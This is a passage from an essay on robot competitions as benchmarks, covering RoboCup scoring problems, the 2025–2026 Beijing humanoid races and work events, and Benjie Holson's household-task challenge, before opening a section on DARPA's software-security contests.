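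By 2020 walking robots had overcome much of the clumsiness that Sofge had mocked. A newer Atlas did a backflip in 2017 and danced in a video released in December 2020. These were rehearsed routines, and the videos did not show how many attempts had failed, but no robot in Pomona could have done them even once. Boston Dynamics also began general sales of Spot, a four-legged robot, in 2020. Templeton's advice to look past the falls had held up well, but humanoids were not yet doing regular work, and Google's parent company had closed SCHAFT in 2018.

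Sofge had warned that without a second contest the first would be little more than "a grim status update". DARPA never repeated the Robotics Challenge, although it later ran a contest for robots exploring tunnels and caves, which a team using four-legged robots won in 2021. Humanoids improved anyway, largely through companies' own work and through software that learned to walk by trial and error in simulation, so Pratt had been right to single out deep learning.

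By 2025 humanoids could run a half-marathon, and dozens of companies were building them, so the variety Pratt foresaw had begun to appear. Deployment was still narrow. In 2024 a logistics company began paying to use Digit, a two-legged robot that moves plastic crates, in a warehouse in Georgia. Pratt had hoped in 2015 that the contest would bring forward advances that were then 10 to 15 years away. Paid work for humanoids came nine years later, not much sooner than his estimate implied without the contest.

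Disaster work, the purpose of the programme, changed least. In November 2024, the operator of Fukushima Daiichi recovered its first sample of the plant's estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel. The sample weighed less than a gram, and the operator retrieved it with a remote-controlled telescopic device built for the job.

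## RoboCup, a yearly contest with a goal set for 2050

RoboCup has taken place every year since 1997, except 2020, because of Covid. It has no prize comparable to the large ones DARPA offered for its robot contests, but DARPA ended each of those series within a few years. RoboCup's goal is that by 2050 a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots will beat the human world champions at football under the official rules. The goal dates from the year the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. According to the RoboCup Federation's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026), the founders wanted a challenge that needed a body as well as a brain.

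The first tournament drew more than 40 teams, and the 2006 one drew 440. Titles can evidently attract entrants even when there is little prize money, as medals did at the English farm shows. RoboCup has separate leagues for simulated players, wheeled robots, humanoids, rescue robots and household robots (RoboCup@Home). Organisers make the rules harder as the robots improve, which pushes teams towards the 2050 goal but makes their progress difficult to measure.

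### Behnke's case for contests

In *Robot Competitions* (2006), Behnke argued that well-designed contests could be "ideal benchmarks" for robotics research. He had a stake in this, since he competed in the humanoid league and wrote its rules for that year. But he was right to criticize the alternative, in which a laboratory usually builds a robot, chooses its tasks and films it succeeding in its own lab. The film shows that the robot worked once, but not how often it fails or whether it would cope with slightly different conditions. In a contest, every team has to do the same task in the same unfamiliar place at a scheduled time.

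Behnke also thought the results were reliable. A team from Osaka had just won the overall humanoid title for the third year running, which would be unlikely if luck decided most matches. Among ten equally good teams, the first year's winner would have a one in 100 chance of winning the next two titles.

This is good evidence that RoboCup can rank teams. Behnke went further and called the number of goals an objective performance measure, but also wanted the rules to become harder as robots improved. Goals can still measure performance within one tournament, but they cannot be compared between years if the rules have become harder. Even under fixed rules, football results depend on the opponent, which is why Müller excluded such contests from his benchmarks.

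### What goals and points leave out

The average goal difference across a league is zero every year, however well the robots play, because each goal counts for one team and against another. A big win shows only that one team was much better than the other. CGTN (2025) reported that Tsinghua University's humanoids won matches 16–0, 12–0 and 9–0 in 2025 but won the final only 5–3. The final was probably closer because the other finalist was stronger than the earlier opponents, not because Tsinghua's robots had become worse.

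Even repeated matches between the same teams don't show how much the teams have improved. In 2026, B-Human, from Bremen, played HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, six times. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores as 11–1, 6–1, 8–1, 6–0, 9–0 and 13–3. The scores could have been the same whether both teams improved enormously during the season or not at all. Rules also distort the margins. None of B-Human's 15 matches at the German Open and RoboCup ended with a lead of more than ten goals, and nine ended with a lead of exactly ten, presumably because the organisers stop a match when a team reaches that lead. At two later events in China, B-Human won by as many as 24 goals.

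The task in the humanoid league has changed greatly over the years. At first, robots walked around a pole and took penalty kicks. The smallest class began two-a-side matches in 2005, and the next size up followed in 2010. In 2015, according to *RoboCup 2016 Humanoid TeenSize Winner NimbRo* (2018), artificial grass replaced the carpet, and the lines painted on it were no longer a clear white. The ball, previously orange, now only had to be at least half white, and the goalposts at both ends were white. So a team could have improved its robots' vision and balance considerably and still played worse than the year before.

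RoboCup@Home awards points for household tasks, so its scores do not depend on an opponent, but they are still a misleading record of progress. Matamoros, Seib and colleagues (2019), in *RoboCup@Home*, report that the best team in the object-handling test earned 42.5 per cent of the available points in 2015 and 26.3 per cent in 2016. In 2017 the organisers replaced this test with storing groceries and setting a table, and no team earned more than 6 per cent in either. These falls do not show an equal loss of dexterity, because the organisers adjust the tests, points and difficulty every year, as Matamoros and colleagues, who competed and refereed in the league, warn. They do think, however, that teams had gone back to basic grasping as the tests became more ambitious.

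### Replaying old teams

The simulated leagues avoid these problems, because a program from 2010 can still play exactly as it did then. In the two-dimensional league, programs control players on a flat virtual pitch. The organisers left the simulator essentially unchanged from 2003 to 2007 and again from 2010 to 2015. In *Progress in RoboCup Revisited*, Gabel, Falkenberg and Godehardt had the four semi-finalists from each year of the second period play more than 17,000 matches. The table gives the average result of each year's teams against teams from all the other years.

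| Teams from | Goals scored per match | Goals conceded per match |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.15 | 2.68 |
| 2011 | 1.44 | 1.75 |
| 2012 | 1.57 | 1.72 |
| 2013 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 2014 | 2.04 | 1.03 |
| 2015 | 2.08 | 1.06 |

The teams clearly improved, but more slowly than in the first period. Between 2003 and 2007, goals scored rose 3.3-fold and goals conceded fell 8.6-fold. Between 2010 and 2014, goals scored rose 1.8-fold and goals conceded fell 2.6-fold, and the teams of 2015 were no better than those of 2014. Gabel and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the higher standard of play at the start of the second period. Computers kept getting faster throughout, so the slowdown is a small counterexample to the acceleration argument, measured on a steadier scale than most contests can provide.

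Replays also show how much luck a tournament involves. Prokopenko, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League*, had each pair of the top eight teams of 2016 play about 4,000 games. Over these games, the tournament's third-place team ranked sixth, and its fifth-place team ranked third.

Gabel and colleagues tested whether new teams were merely learning to beat their latest rivals, which is one form of the measure-target confusion. If they were, old programs should have started to do better again as they aged. Instead, the old programs lost roughly 10 to 20 per cent of their strength each year. But every team could still have depended on quirks of the simulator. At the 2001 tournament, the organisers secretly halved players' top speed in one half of the pitch. Spectators could see that something had changed, but none of the programs could identify the problem.

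Reassembling the physical robots of 2010 for a tournament would be difficult. The practical alternative for physical robots is a fixed technical test, such as the time a robot needs to walk a set distance on a specified surface. That time does not depend on which other robots enter.

### Winning by engineering to the rules

A common test may not reward good research. Anderson, Baltes and Cheng (2011) argue in *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* that contests need detailed rules to be fair, but that these rules encourage solutions that work only under them. In 1999 one team complained that the field's lines were 2 millimetres too wide for its vision system, and one of the three authors had to repaint them.

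Anderson and colleagues give the example of the league for small wheeled robots, where teams relied heavily on devices that shoot the ball at great speed and on "dribble bars", which keep the ball with a robot as it turns. The researchers say these devices have no equivalent in human football and were easier to develop than intelligent play. In the rescue league, organisers fitted one arena with angled floor panels, and teams prepared for those panels instead of rough ground in general. In 2005 a rescue team could also multiply its score by detecting the same victim with several kinds of sensor. An operator could find the victim on camera and then point heat, motion and carbon dioxide sensors at the same spot, so extra sensors raised the score without helping the robot to search.

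The teams also help write the rules. Anderson and colleagues point out that a team that has invested in a special device will want it to stay legal. Most rescue robots relied on some teleoperation, so there was little pressure for rules that rewarded autonomy.

The rescue examples are convincing, but the wheeled-robot example looks weaker now. Behnke noticed that solutions such as team play tended to appear first in the leagues with simpler robots and spread to the others later. Hasselbring and colleagues write that the system coordinating B-Human's humanoids in 2026 resembles those used more than 20 years ago by teams of simulated and small wheeled robots.

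They also adopted a published method for assigning players to positions, which makes the longest run as short as possible, then the second-longest, and so on. Ten outfield players can fill ten positions in 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways. Checking them all took about 150 milliseconds, too long for software that recalculates 60 times a second. The team ranked all the distances and replaced them, from shortest to longest, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each number is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, so the assignment with the lowest total also keeps the longest run as short as possible. A standard algorithm can find the lowest total about 7,000 times faster than checking every assignment.

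To counter narrow solutions, Anderson and colleagues helped to develop HuroCup, a contest in which the same humanoid enters eight events, including a sprint, weightlifting, basketball, wall climbing and a "marathon" of 42.195 metres. A powerful throwing motor helps in basketball but makes the robot heavier in the other events. The rules are deliberately vague about colours and measurements. When about half the teams used infrared sensors in the obstacle run, the organisers added gates and holes that such sensors detect badly, and fewer teams used the sensors afterwards.

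HuroCup discourages event-specific hardware more than event-specific software, since a robot can store a separate program for each event without extra weight. The organisers add up the scores, so a robot could win by excelling at some events and failing others. Ranking robots by their worst event would be a stricter test of versatility. The organisers also keep changing the events, so HuroCup's scores are no easier to compare over time than RoboCup's.

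### What later rules fixed

RoboCup@Home's organisers have made it much harder to prepare for one exact set of conditions. They banned markers on objects in the second year, and later banned the headset microphones that had kept out the noise of the hall. Raphael Memmesheimer, a five-time winner, writes in Robohub's *Competing in RoboCup@Home and winning the 2026 best paper award* (2026) that teams now have two days to prepare their robots for a model apartment they have never seen and up to 50 new objects, many of them from local shops. His team developed software that automatically labels about 60 per cent of the training images. The method works in any apartment, but the score now depends partly on how quickly engineers can retrain the robot, and ordinary households will not have engineers to do this.

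RoboCup@Home also supports Behnke's distrust of demonstrations. When teams could choose what to show, their robots helped carry a table, watered plants and moved a tray with two hands. The organisers then added many of these tasks to the standard tests, and few teams attempted them. Matamoros and colleagues report the referees' explanation that teams had been able to make last-minute adjustments for the demonstrations, and that these often decided whether a demonstration worked.

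Behnke had conceded that a score for a whole robot doesn't show which part failed, and he wanted separate tests of subsystems. After robots in RoboCup@Home kept failing to follow spoken commands, the organisers tested speech recognition on its own and concluded that the robots had trouble mainly in interpreting the commands, not in recognising the words. The European Union's RoCKIn contest included such tests in its design. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, explain that it scored complete tasks separately from single functions, which it tested in a precisely defined set-up. The rescue contest euRathlon and the European Robotics League later did the same. Organisers can repeat a test of one function for years even if they change the larger task. None of these changes addresses the complaint that teams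 influence the rules.

### The 2026 tournament

RoboCup 2026 took place in Incheon, South Korea, in July, with 364 teams from 45 countries expected, according to The Straits Times' *Will the next Messi be a robot?* (2026). The organisers had merged the humanoid league, where many teams used to build their own robots, with a league in which every team used the same small model. The new Humanoid Soccer League has three divisions, based on robot size and weight. Tsinghua beat China Agricultural University 6–2 in the Large Division final, as Yang (2026) reported. B-Human won the Middle Division, scoring 73 goals and conceding three in eight matches.

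The winners of all three divisions used robots from one Beijing company, Booster Robotics (2026), which says 38 of the 59 humanoid teams used its machines. UT Austin (2026), whose team came fourth in the Large Division, reports that the number of teams in that division rose from four to 22 in a year and that many of them used Booster's T1. Teams can succeed soon after buying robots. In 2025, HTWK Robots won the final of the smallest humanoid class 11–0 with machines it had only just received, according to heise online's *RoboCup* (2025). B-Human had worked with its new robots for less than six months before the 2026 season.

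For these teams, the contest no longer tests mechanical design, but it still tests the software that makes robots walk. B-Human used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to teach its robots to walk, kick and get up after a fall. Hasselbring and colleagues credit the team's success to these skills and to the team-play software it had already developed on smaller robots.

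Shared hardware makes it easier to compare teams within one year, since differences in their results must come mostly from software, but harder to compare results between years. In June 2025, Booster's founder, Cheng Hao, told The Asia Business Daily (*China Hosts First Humanoid Robot Soccer Tournament*) that humanoid players had been slow and easily damaged a year earlier, but could now move at up to 1 metre a second and get up by themselves. Much of that improvement came from replacing home-made robots with factory-made ones. Teams can make that switch only once, so the jump is weak evidence of how fast they will improve from now on.

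Robots that teams bought still needed adjustment. UT Austin's team borrowed a third robot in Incheon and spent much of the first two days adapting its software to different cameras and firmware. The field was larger than the team's field at home, which exposed weaknesses in how the robots located themselves and searched for the ball. At free kicks, a robot repeatedly tried to pass to a teammate when none was on the field.

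After the official competition, B-Human beat HTWK Robots 4–0 in the first eleven-a-side match between humanoids. The RoboCup Federation called it a full game, but DFKI (2026), the German research centre that co-runs B-Human, says it lasted one half. The field measured 22 by 14 metres, about 4% of the area of a standard professional pitch.

### How far off the 2050 goal is

All of B-Human's published results for 2026 are against other robots. RoboCup's trustees have played friendly matches against wheeled robots, but Cheng described matches between humanoids and people only as a future possibility. He told the Taipei Times (2025) that the robots would first have to be completely safe, and that winning would not matter in such a match.

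Cheng also compared the robots of 2025 to children of five or six. He sells the robots, so his comparison needs an independent test. A yearly match against children of a fixed age would test it, if the robots were safe enough. It would also give robot football the consistent benchmark it lacks, because six-year-olds play at much the same level every year.

The robots are still far behind professional footballers. B-Human's robots reach 2 metres a second, while professionals can sprint at more than 8. Robot matches usually last 20 minutes instead of 90. The robots locate themselves mainly by the field markings, because the team has no reliable way to detect the goals. Hasselbring and colleagues list tracking and playing balls in the air first among their future work, so the best team in its division cannot yet deal with crosses or headers.

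The goal is still possible with 24 years left, especially since software has improved quickly in other fields. Tactics will probably be easier than building robot bodies that can sprint, turn sharply and take tackles for 90 minutes without injuring anyone. We can't predict when such bodies will exist from RoboCup's results, because they don't show a rate of progress.

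## Humanoid races and household tasks, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, humanoid robots have raced at two yearly contests in Beijing, a half-marathon in April and the World Humanoid Robot Games in August. Unlike football scores, running times do not depend on the opponent, so anyone can compare them from year to year, like the javelin throws in Müller's example. The times have improved very quickly. The Games also test robots on jobs such as making beds and closing valves, with much worse results.

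The American roboticist Benjie Holson found the first Games disappointing because people want robots to do chores. In September 2025 he published a list of household tasks and promised medals to whoever did them first. He thought the hardest might take a year or more, but robots completed most of the list in about three months.

### Faster than any person

Tiangong Ultra won the first half-marathon for humanoid robots in 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds. It fell once, needed three battery changes and followed a person running ahead of it. Only six of the 21 starters finished. The 2026 winner, from the Chinese smartphone company Honor, took 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to AP's *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026). That is more than six minutes faster than the human world record.

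During the run, the robot crashed into a barricade, fell and waited for its handlers to stand it up again, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). More than 100 teams entered, about five times as many as in 2025. Neither article gives the number of finishers or battery changes in 2026, so they show how fast the best robots were but not how reliable the entrants were as a whole.

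The gains at the Games were similar. The table combines the winning half-marathon times with the best Games results for both years, from *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026).

| Event | 2025 | 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 2.5 times as fast |
| 400 metres | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 2.3 times as fast |
| 1,500 metres | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 2.8 times as fast |
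| Half-marathon | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s | 3.2 times as fast |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | 3.5 times as high |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | 3.9 times as far |

The 100-metre times seem to support the argument that progress is accelerating. In 2022 the Guinness record for a two-legged robot was 24.73 seconds, according to Boston 25 News' *2,000 humanoid robots take part in robot olympics* (2026). The best time fell by about 3 seconds over the next three years, and by almost 13 seconds in the year after that.

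Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who helped build an earlier record-holder called Cassie, told Scientific American that the robots of 2026 showed no scientific advance in walking. He attributed the change to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". Robots still learn to run by practising in simulation, as Cassie did. The biggest change was in the number of people trying, with the Games growing from 280 teams and just over 500 robots to 666 teams and 2,056 robots.

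Tiangong robots from one Beijing centre, X-Humanoid, set the best sprint time in both years, so new entrants do not explain the result. Extra work on the same machines probably explains much of it. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports times of 9.39, 8.86 and 8.64 seconds within a single edition of the Games. An 8 per cent gain in a few days comes from tuning, as did the improvement in DARPA's desert vehicles during their week at the speedway.

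Heat had been the main obstacle over long distances. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that motors could already manage short runs but overheated on longer ones, and that Honor dealt with this by cooling them with circulating liquid. Performance improved more in the half-marathon than in any of the track races, which fits Ding's account.

The clock stopped at the finish line, so teams had little reason to develop braking for their sprinting robots, though a robot that works near people would need it. After the 100-metre final, several robots, including the champion, ran into a padded barrier. Sparks flew, staff sprayed the fallen machines with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers.

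### How much of the gain was autonomy?

A teleoperated Honor robot crossed the half-marathon finish line first in 2026, in 48 minutes 19 seconds. The organisers gave the title to the autonomous robot that finished 2 minutes 7 seconds later, about 4 per cent slower, because their rules counted teleoperated runs for less. Judging by this one pair, running without an operator made little difference to speed on this course, so the threefold gain in speed since 2025 must have come almost entirely from better bodies and leg control.

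The gain in autonomy is harder to quantify. About 38 per cent of the 2026 entries ran without a human pilot, but they followed a rehearsed, pre-mapped route with support crews behind them. Fern calls this specialised autonomy and compares it to the first self-driving cars, which could only keep to a lane. He would have been more impressed by a robot that could cross a crowded market it had never seen.

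Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, called the race a "stupid publicity stunt". He told Scientific American that people see a robot perform one feat and credit it with the general competence of a human who could do the same. A person who can run a half-marathon can also walk through a crowd without hurting anyone, but nobody had shown that Honor's robot could. Brooks is right that this inference is mistaken, but he goes too far in saying that nothing in the race was useful. A machine that runs for 50 minutes without overheating has solved a problem that any robot doing sustained physical work will face.

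Robots at the Games also became more autonomous. Most were remote-controlled in 2025, according to Open Magazine's *The Robot Olympics* (2026). In 2026 the organisers required full autonomy in every sporting event except the 100-metre and 400-metre hurdles, according to *China Focus* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua. On an empty track, however, a fully autonomous robot mostly has to stay in a lane about 2 metres wide.

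Robots were much slower when they had to react to their surroundings. X-Humanoid won the flat 400 metres in 38 seconds, but *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a winning time of 4 minutes 11.44 seconds for the 400-metre obstacle race. Zhang and colleagues give the same time for the four-robot relay, which only one team completed, so one of the two reports is presumably mistaken. Whichever race the time belongs to, the robots took more than six times as long to cover 400 metres as in the flat race.

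### The jobs at the same Games

Work tasks made up 21 of the 51 events in 2026, and organisers held some of them in real buildings. At a Beijing fire station, each robot had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous substances, shut three valves of different types and put out a fire with an extinguisher. Judges placed the substances and chose the valves at random. Twelve teams competed on 16 August and three finished, according to Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026). Rain and changing light interfered with the robots' vision. One of the finishers moved slowly by a firefighter's standards and needed two tries to aim the extinguisher.

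The team from Tiangong, whose robot set the sprint record, completed one of the three tasks. X-Humanoid, which made both the sprinting and firefighting robots, had entered four models in about 40 events, all running on one software platform. Its success in sprinting evidently didn't carry over to firefighting, even though the robots shared some software.

Robots did better in other events. In one, set in a mock restaurant, they had to pick up model buns with tongs, heat them in a microwave and fill a cup with hot water. Beijing Daily reporter 杨 (2026) writes in *“硅基帮手”迈出走向生活的第一步* that 16 teams took part and that the winner did all three tasks autonomously. Some of the scoring was lenient. For example, judges deducted points for the microwave timer only if the robot missed the five-minute mark by more than a minute.

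In the household event, 38 teams competed in a real apartment. Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) lists 75 points for tidying the living room, 100 for folding clothes and 125 for washing and hanging laundry. Partway through, a voice told the robot to fetch a parcel and then resume its work. The winning company, Galbot, said a fully autonomous run took more than 20 minutes. Nobody seems to have timed a person on the same chores for comparison.

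These events barely existed in 2025, so there is no trend yet. Quartz's *China's robot Olympics just ended* reports that the winner of a cleaning contest that year tidied a staged hotel room in under nine minutes, while other robots froze until technicians stepped in. That result can't be compared directly with the 2026 one, because in 2026 the robots worked in a real hotel and had half an hour to deliver luggage, restock a room and make the bed.

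Teams could choose teleoperation in the work events, but it halved their score, and in the household event a single human intervention made the whole run count as teleoperated. Autonomy therefore made sense only if a team expected its robot to earn at least half as many points alone as it would with an operator before the penalty. One competitor told Beijing Daily that more teams chose autonomy than the year before. If the penalty was the same in both years, more teams must have believed that their robots could meet that threshold.

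The disadvantage is that the final score combines how much of the work a robot completed with how much it did by itself, which a buyer would want to know separately. A robot could score 150 out of 300 by doing everything under remote control or by doing half the work by itself. The official results of the 2015 Robotics Challenge similarly left out what the operators did.

Liu Weiliang, a Beijing official who helped to run the Games, told Xinhua that performance in these events "provides evidence of commercial viability". One run is only weak evidence of this, because it cannot show that a robot would make a hotel's beds every day, or do so at an acceptable cost. Gong Xiao of the organising committee was more cautious, saying in Beijing Daily that autonomous robots had done better in the preliminary rounds than many people expected but could still go wrong after a slight change in an object's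 material, softness or angle.

Chinese state media promoted the Games heavily, which makes their reports of failure more believable than their reports of success.

### Why fast running says little about handling objects

Engineers can simulate running well because a runner's feet touch only the ground and every stride is much like the last. This lets software practise through reinforcement learning, with as many simulated falls as necessary. In Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026), Sangbae Kim of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says that reinforcement learning solved much of the problem of walking on two legs, and that motors with controllable springiness made this possible. Robots with conventional motors, he says, broke when a learned movement went wrong.

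Household objects vary far more than a running track. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, says that to load a dishwasher, a robot must see each object under whatever light there is, work out a grip and the right force, decide where to put the object and plan the next move. He says the hardest part is noticing that something has gone wrong, such as a plate slipping, and deciding what to do about it. A running robot that drifts a few centimetres to one side can correct the error on its next stride, but a robot that drops a plate cannot undo the mistake.

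Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, told Xinhua that models trained on enough data succeed almost every time in controlled settings, but that performance can drop sharply when the object or the surroundings change. Wang sells humanoids, so this admission goes against his commercial interest. He thinks the real breakthrough will be a robot that can follow simple instructions to do about 80 per cent of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar place, and he expects it within ten years at most, perhaps within two or three.

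Racing and housework also call for different bodies. Ding points out that the fastest running robots have huge hip and knee motors, light shins and arms just big enough for balance. Such arms are poorly suited to lifting a suitcase, so a team that optimises its robot for the half-marathon may well make it worse at housework.

Some of the progress will still be useful. Falls were the most memorable failures of the 2015 Robotics Challenge, and a humanoid that can run 21 kilometres has much better control of its balance than those robots had. Jonathan Hurst, who co-created Cassie and co-founded the company that makes the warehouse robot Digit, told AP that true progress would show in factories and warehouses where humanoids work by themselves for hours. His company has spent much of the past two years making Digit safe in one kind of building.

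### Holson's list

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson based his tasks on what current methods could not do. The method that worked best in 2025 was learning from demonstration. A person guides a robot through a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. The method had produced impressive videos of robots folding towels. Holson thought towels happened to suit it, because a robot can fold them by pinching and pulling, without a sense of touch and even with errors of a centimetre or more.

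He saw four limits. The operator could not feel forces at the robot's wrist, could do little with the robot's fingers beyond opening and closing them, had no sense of touch, and could place things only to within 1 to 3 centimetres. He then looked for chores that would require a robot to exceed these limits, and demonstrated each one himself in a silver bodysuit.

The table shows the 15 tasks and who had done them when he published a second list, early in 2026.

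| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a push door with a round knob (IHMC) | Go through a push door that closes itself (nobody) | Go through a pull door that closes itself (Physical Intelligence) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (Physical Intelligence) | Turn a sock inside out (Physical Intelligence) | Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out (nobody) |
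| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels (Physical Intelligence) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (Physical Intelligence) | Unlock a door with a key (Physical Intelligence, easier version) |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog-waste bag (Physical Intelligence) | Peel an orange without a tool (nobody) |
| Wet cleaning | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge (Physical Intelligence) | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper (Physical Intelligence) | Wash a greasy pan (Physical Intelligence) |

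IHMC, the institute that came second in the 2015 Robotics Challenge, won the first medal in October 2025 by getting through the door in 18 seconds. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops general-purpose robot software, won most of the other medals with entries it published on 22 December.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company started from an existing model, π0.6, which takes in camera images and instructions and outputs movements. The company had already trained this model on many kinds of robot activity. For each of Holson's tasks, staff collected new demonstrations, usually less than nine hours' worth, and trained the model further on them. The company calls this work a side project. The robots that won the "Humanoid Olympics" were not especially humanoid. They had simple pincer grippers and stayed in place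 for some tasks. Holson's rules allowed wheels, and he had asked his readers to vote on whether robots fixed to a table should count.

Physical Intelligence departed from the tasks in a few places. Its robot picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had dropped it into his own palm and turned it round with his fingers. The robot also peeled the orange with a metal tool, which broke the rules, and the company did not count that as a success. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks, which seems to include the orange. Without the orange, the company completed ten, and two other teams completed one each.

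### What a video proves

To win a medal, a team had to send Holson an uncut video at normal speed that showed a robot doing the task autonomously and taking at most ten times as long as he had. These conditions prevent teams from speeding up the film or splicing together the good parts of several attempts, but not from filming until the robot gets it right. A robot that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 takes, and the video of that success would look no different from that of a robot that never fails. A viewer also cannot check whether someone is controlling the robot from another room.

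Holson's contest shares a weakness that Behnke saw in laboratory films, since every team supplied its own doors, socks and peanut butter. It is better than an ordinary demonstration mainly because someone outside the company chose the tasks.

Physical Intelligence published its success rates, which the rules did not require. On average, its robots completed the tasks 52 per cent of the time and got 72 per cent of the way through them. At that completion rate, a robot that had to do three such chores in a row would finish all three about one time in seven.

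A later record is harder to assess. According to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled an orange without tools in April 2026, 35 per cent faster than Physical Intelligence had with a tool, and was 25 per cent faster on the key task and 30 per cent faster on the sock task. Holson accepts a new winner only if it is at least 25 per cent faster than the old one. His contest therefore rewards speed once a task has been done, although a household would gain more from a robot that fails less often.

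### Why the list fell so quickly

Holson told Scientific American that he had expected some bronze tasks to be completed in the first month or two, silver and gold in the six months after that, and the hardest in a year to a year and a half. Two forecasts in his original post have held up. He thought somebody would get through the round-knob door by December 2025, and IHMC did it two months early. He also thought hanging up the dress shirt was three to ten years away, and nobody had done it by the time of his second list. His forecasts were wrong mainly for tasks between those two in difficulty.

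Holson says he misjudged what those tasks required. He had assumed that spreading peanut butter and turning a key needed a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence used no force sensors. A camera near the gripper can show the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the software apparently infers the force from that. Holson had also expected the sock and the key to need hands with many fingers, but pincers were enough.

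Other experts had made similar assumptions. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued that investors were wasting hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training these robots, largely because the training lacked data about touch. The sandwich and key results count against that argument, at least for tasks of this difficulty, but they do not refute it, because a robot that fails half the time is not dexterous in any ordinary sense.

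Much of the progress behind Physical Intelligence's solution happened before Holson published his list, but nobody had tested for it. The company gave the same task training to a standard vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but not from robots. That model never completed a task and got only 9 per cent of the way through on average. Most of the ability therefore came from the company's earlier training on robot data. Because the team could solve ten tasks as a side project with a model it already had, the three months between challenge and solution mostly reflect how long it took somebody to try.

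Holson, an expert, thought robots were further from doing the tasks on his list than they were, whereas the driverless car contest had made that technology look nearly finished when it wasn't. His list was useful because he had written down beforehand why he thought the tasks were hard, so the results exposed the mistake in his reasoning. Few organisers of prize contests explain so precisely why they think a task is hard.

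The tasks also suited imitation of demonstrations, the method Holson had hoped to challenge. Each task is short, happens in one place and can be recorded hundreds of times. Robots can probably learn most tasks of that kind by imitation if somebody records enough demonstrations. Physical Intelligence calls the list a good test of general ability, and it was in one respect, because a single model served as the starting point for every task. But the robots trained separately for each chore, and none had to make a sandwich for the first time in an unfamiliar kitchen.

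Holson says that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He told Scientific American that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data, so days of data collection become weeks or months. He still cut his estimate of the wait for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. The revision is reasonable because he had expected even a useful demonstration to take much longer. The remaining years are for making the robots reliable and safe, which his contest does not measure.

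### The harder list, and two other attempts

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson replaced the finished tasks with 15 new ones. None of the old tasks needed speed, but several of the new ones do, such as catching an egg thrown from at least 3 feet away, hammering in a nail and throwing a yo-yo. Others involve long sequences, such as taking a rubbish bag out of the house, down some steps and through a gate, then wheeling the bin to the kerb. In one task, a robot and a person carry a coffee table through a door together. The task Holson seems to dread most is putting on a duvet cover. A robot is allowed 46 minutes for it, ten times as long as he took.

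He also revised the cleaning tasks, because readers had complained that a robot could pass the first list's versions by waving a sponge about. The new version requires a counter with no trace of ketchup. He dropped the rule that videos must run at normal speed, because companies would not follow it, but videos must still be uncut. He admits he is less confident in his guesses about difficulty than he used to be.

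Reliability will matter more as tasks get longer, even if the only evidence is a video. Early in 2026 the American company Figure showed a humanoid doing a four-minute sequence of 61 actions without help, according to the newsletter issue *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. The video shows only one successful run. If a single mistake would spoil the sequence, the robot needs a success rate of about 99.8 per cent on each action to finish nine times in ten.

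The US standards agency, NIST, has helped plan a set of humanoid challenges for a robotics conference in Santa Clara, California, on 6 to 9 December 2026. Teams may use teleoperation, but judges will score autonomy separately. This is better than halving scores, as Beijing did, because it will distinguish robots that reach the same total with different amounts of teleoperation. Unlike Holson's videos, the contest will also put every team on the same course in front of the same judges. Separate scores will be most informative if the judges also count how often people intervene and let each robot repeat the tasks, because a single autonomous success, live or on film, is little evidence of reliability.

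The US Army has also turned to a contest to explore uses for humanoids, Terrill (2026) reported in October in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*. An army can base tasks on what its soldiers need rather than on what entrants can already do, and those tasks can stay the same as the robots improve. If the Army repeats its contest with the same tasks, even a year in which every robot fails will provide a baseline for later results.

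## DARPA's two software-security contests, 2016 and 2023 to 2025

DARPA has twice offered prizes for computer systems that find and repair flaws in software without human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, the systems worked on small programs written for the contest. In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, they worked on widely used open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems repaired 25 per cent of the planted flaws in the semifinal and 68 per cent in the final a year later.

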